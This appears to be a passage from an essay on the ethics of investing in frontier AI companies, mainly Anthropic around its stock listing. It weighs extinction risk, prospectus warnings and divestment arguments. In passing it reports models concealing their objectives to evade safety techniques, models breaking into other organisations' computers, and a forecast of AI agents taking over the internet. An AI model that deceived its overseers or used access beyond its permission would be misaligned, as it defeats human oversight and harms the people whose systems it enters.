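Multiplying the probability by the number of deaths doesn't settle the matter either. With about eight billion people alive, a 10% chance of extinction means 800 million expected deaths, and a one-in-a-million chance means 8,000, which is more than died in many of the atrocities that lead investors to exclude a company. Almost any probability above zero, even a made-up one, would then justify exclusion.

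The forecasts are also hard to apply to a single company. Amodei's range concerns AI as a whole, whereas the Norwegian rules judge companies one at a time. If a developer raises the chance of extinction from 10% to 10.5%, it adds 40 million expected deaths, and if its safety research lowers the chance to 9.5%, it prevents as many. People who agree on 10% can still disagree about which of these a particular company is doing, and those who think the chance is negligible won't think either effect matters much.

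The evidence about AI is weaker than in the Indonesian forest case, where the Council on Ethics knew how contact with outsiders spreads disease. Researchers have observed parts of the process that critics fear, but nothing close to a catastrophe. According to Nolan, Anthropic says its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. Anthropic adds that its ability to measure how well the models follow human intentions "may decline as a result".

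When the Mestad committee let missing information count against a company, it meant facts the company could supply. AI developers may not know whether their models are safe, and that is hardly more reassuring than a company failing to disclose what it knows. An investor could reasonably judge the risk unacceptable on these grounds, but another could apply the same test honestly and decide that the evidence isn't yet strong enough.

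### The developers' warnings as evidence

Anthropic devoted 69,800 words of its prospectus to risks, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, by Mills's count. It told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies disclose risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so their lawyers have reason to include remote ones, and this warning may not be the confession it resembles. Anthropic also listed the risk that people might come to see the use of its models as "digital slavery", according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*.

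Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic played down the danger. In his reading, the company mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, to sound as much like a normal company as possible. Mills calls these the wildest risk factors in the history of stock market listings. Both may be right, since the warnings are extreme for a prospectus but mild compared with Amodei's 10% to 25% estimate of the risk.

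Claims that outsiders can check are more useful than general warnings. The four break-ins are specific events with identifiable victims. Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Amodei warned in September that within six to twelve months AI could be able to lead a swarm of agents that took over the entire internet. By September 2027, when that period ends, investors should know better how far to trust his forecasts.

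The Graver committee thought investors were not complicit in acts that nobody could have anticipated. Anyone who has read Anthropic's prospectus has at least been warned of the danger, so they can't use that excuse. Shareholders in other frontier developers can't claim ignorance either, since much of the warning applies to their companies too.

Chakravorti complains that Anthropic counted harm to other people only where it might become a cost to shareholders. For instance, the company mentioned overreliance on AI once and never mentioned the loss of human skills. He wants it to publish a "Public Risk Statement" covering who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time and authority to overrule it. An investor worried about complicity needs this document more than she needs a prospectus, because she is concerned about harm to outsiders. A similar statement from OpenAI, Google or xAI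 would be just as useful.

### A dangerous plan without an agreed limit

McKibben's argument against oil companies depended on a published plan and a limit the plan would exceed. AI critics can point to something like such a plan. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core strategy as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and says the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Anthropic has warned that models could pass hard-to-detect flaws on to their successors.

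Governments have not agreed on how capable a model may safely become, or on how much AI research they will let AI do. So a critic can call an AI company's plans dangerous but can't show that they exceed an accepted limit. AI also lacks a unit of harm like the tonne of carbon dioxide, which causes about the same warming whoever emits it. Doubling a model's computing power might make no difference to safety, or might produce the first system that nobody can control.

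The fossil fuel argument therefore fails at its first step for now, but that could change quickly. If governments banned companies from letting AI design its successors without human approval, critics could ask whether each developer's business plan depended on breaking the ban. They could answer without agreeing on the odds of extinction, just as trustees could use the carbon budget without agreeing on how much damage 3°C of warming would do.

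### The moral case for investing

People who invest in frontier AI can offer a moral defence as well as a financial one, beginning with the technology's expected benefits. Anthropic expects AI to help cure diseases and raise productivity in every sector of the economy, according to Mint. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of these deaths, each year of delay would mean about six million deaths that it could have prevented.

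That is a very large loss, and people who want to slow AI down should admit it. But six million is 0.075% of the world's population, so a year's delay would still save more lives on average than it lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points. The benefits are uncertain too. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it could not assure investors that its expected positive impact would come about, so an investor can't fairly dismiss the catastrophe as speculation while treating the cures as certain.

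The second defence is that powerful AI is coming anyway, so it is better to fund the most careful developers. Anthropic came into conflict with the US government by refusing to allow some military uses, which is evidence that it will sometimes keep to its principles even when that hurts the company. As a public benefit corporation, it must also balance shareholders' interests with responsible development, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). The founders control the important votes, so impatient shareholders can't force them to hurry.

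The same control means that worried shareholders can't vote the founders out or force them to slow down. An investor who buys the shares for safety's sake is trusting the seven founders, and competition may push them to take more risks. Straight Arrow News' *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* suggests that analysts could call Anthropic slow and too safe if OpenAI released a more powerful chatbot first. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, David Hsu of the Wharton School objects that the company is asking investors to fund a race while acknowledging that capability could outpace safety.

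So the defence works only if the good the money does, by improving the careful developer's conduct or its position against worse rivals, outweighs the harm it does by speeding up the race. It also can't justify investing in an index fund, which buys shares in careful and careless developers alike.

### Investing and giving away the gains

Some people who feared an AI catastrophe backed Anthropic early and intended to spend their profits on safety work. They argued that the founders could easily have raised the money elsewhere, perhaps from a venture capital firm that would have kept the profits. Their investment also applied Roth Tran's idea of mission hedging to AI, since their shares would gain most if AI advanced quickly, when safety work would be most urgent.

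Suppose an investor buys $1 million of new shares in an AI company, and other people would have supplied 90% of that money if she had refused. Her investment gives the company an extra $100,000. If the shares rise tenfold and she donates the $10 million to safety work, she gives $100 for every extra dollar the company received. The good would outweigh the harm even if a dollar of AI development did ten times as much harm as a dollar of safety work did good.

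But early investors can be harder to replace than this example assumes. A backer known for worrying about AI may help a young company recruit researchers who share the worry, so her $1 million could be worth more to it than a stranger's. If all such backers and researchers had stayed away, Anthropic might have started more slowly or not at all. Its absence might also have left the field to less careful companies, so it's unclear which outcome would have been safer.

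An investor's returns may also arrive too late to pay for any prevention if AI advances very fast, because shares in a private company are hard to sell. A stock market listing reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because safety research takes time however much money it has. A large stake can make the investor reluctant to criticise the company or slow to notice its faults. She could partly guard against this by publishing her concerns before she invests.

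Donating money made from AI would not satisfy someone who thinks that building frontier AI is plainly wrong. A doctor who certified a prisoner as fit for torture would still be complicit if she gave her fee to torture victims. But someone who thinks a careful developer makes the world safer would see no wrongdoing to be complicit in, and would consider the donations a further good.

### What "Financing Our Final Hour" supports

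In *Financing Our Final Hour*, Kemp and colleagues argue that it is immoral to fund activities that endanger future generations, whatever the danger. They propose that institutional investors take a "Financial Hippocratic Oath" not to contribute to global risk through their investments. They add that universities and other institutions founded to last forever have a special reason to prevent catastrophe, because no university would survive the collapse of civilisation.

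The point about universities explains why they should care, but not how selling shares would help them survive. The oath fits the taint argument better, since it concerns what the investor contributes to. Yet one of Anthropic's early backers could take the oath sincerely if she believed the company was lowering the risk. The oath commits investors to a principle without specifying which AI companies violate it.

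Kemp and colleagues are more cautious when they discuss AI itself. They rate it "mixed" on whether it has a clear villain, because the companies that build dangerous systems also research safety. Their example is OpenAI, which in 2019 withheld the code of a language model for fear of misuse. They praise the caution but ask why the company was developing such a "reckless technology" at all.

For technologies with both good and bad uses, they recommend engaging with companies first. Campaigners would draw up watchlists of companies that might develop harmful technology and of customers likely to abuse it. They would ask the companies to disclose contracts in areas of concern, refuse certain collaborators, publish ethical guidelines and discuss the dangers at board meetings. If companies refused or broke their promises, investors would increase the pressure and could eventually divest.

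Investor demands about which customers a company accepts suit surveillance and military targeting, where much of the danger comes from selling to the wrong customer. They are less useful for preventing a catastrophe, because a developer could refuse to sell to any dictator and still lose control of a model in its own laboratory. Investors would also need to make demands about how companies test and contain their systems.

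Kemp and colleagues thought an investor campaign might become appropriate if companies developed advanced AI irresponsibly. There is now some evidence that they have. Models from two leading developers have broken into other organisations' computers, and according to the *AI Safety Index*, four developers have weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their systems became too dangerous. An investor doesn't need to know the probability of extinction to judge whether a company tests its models carelessly or breaks its safety promises. If it does, she can object to a present wrong, and the taint argument no longer depends entirely on a forecast.
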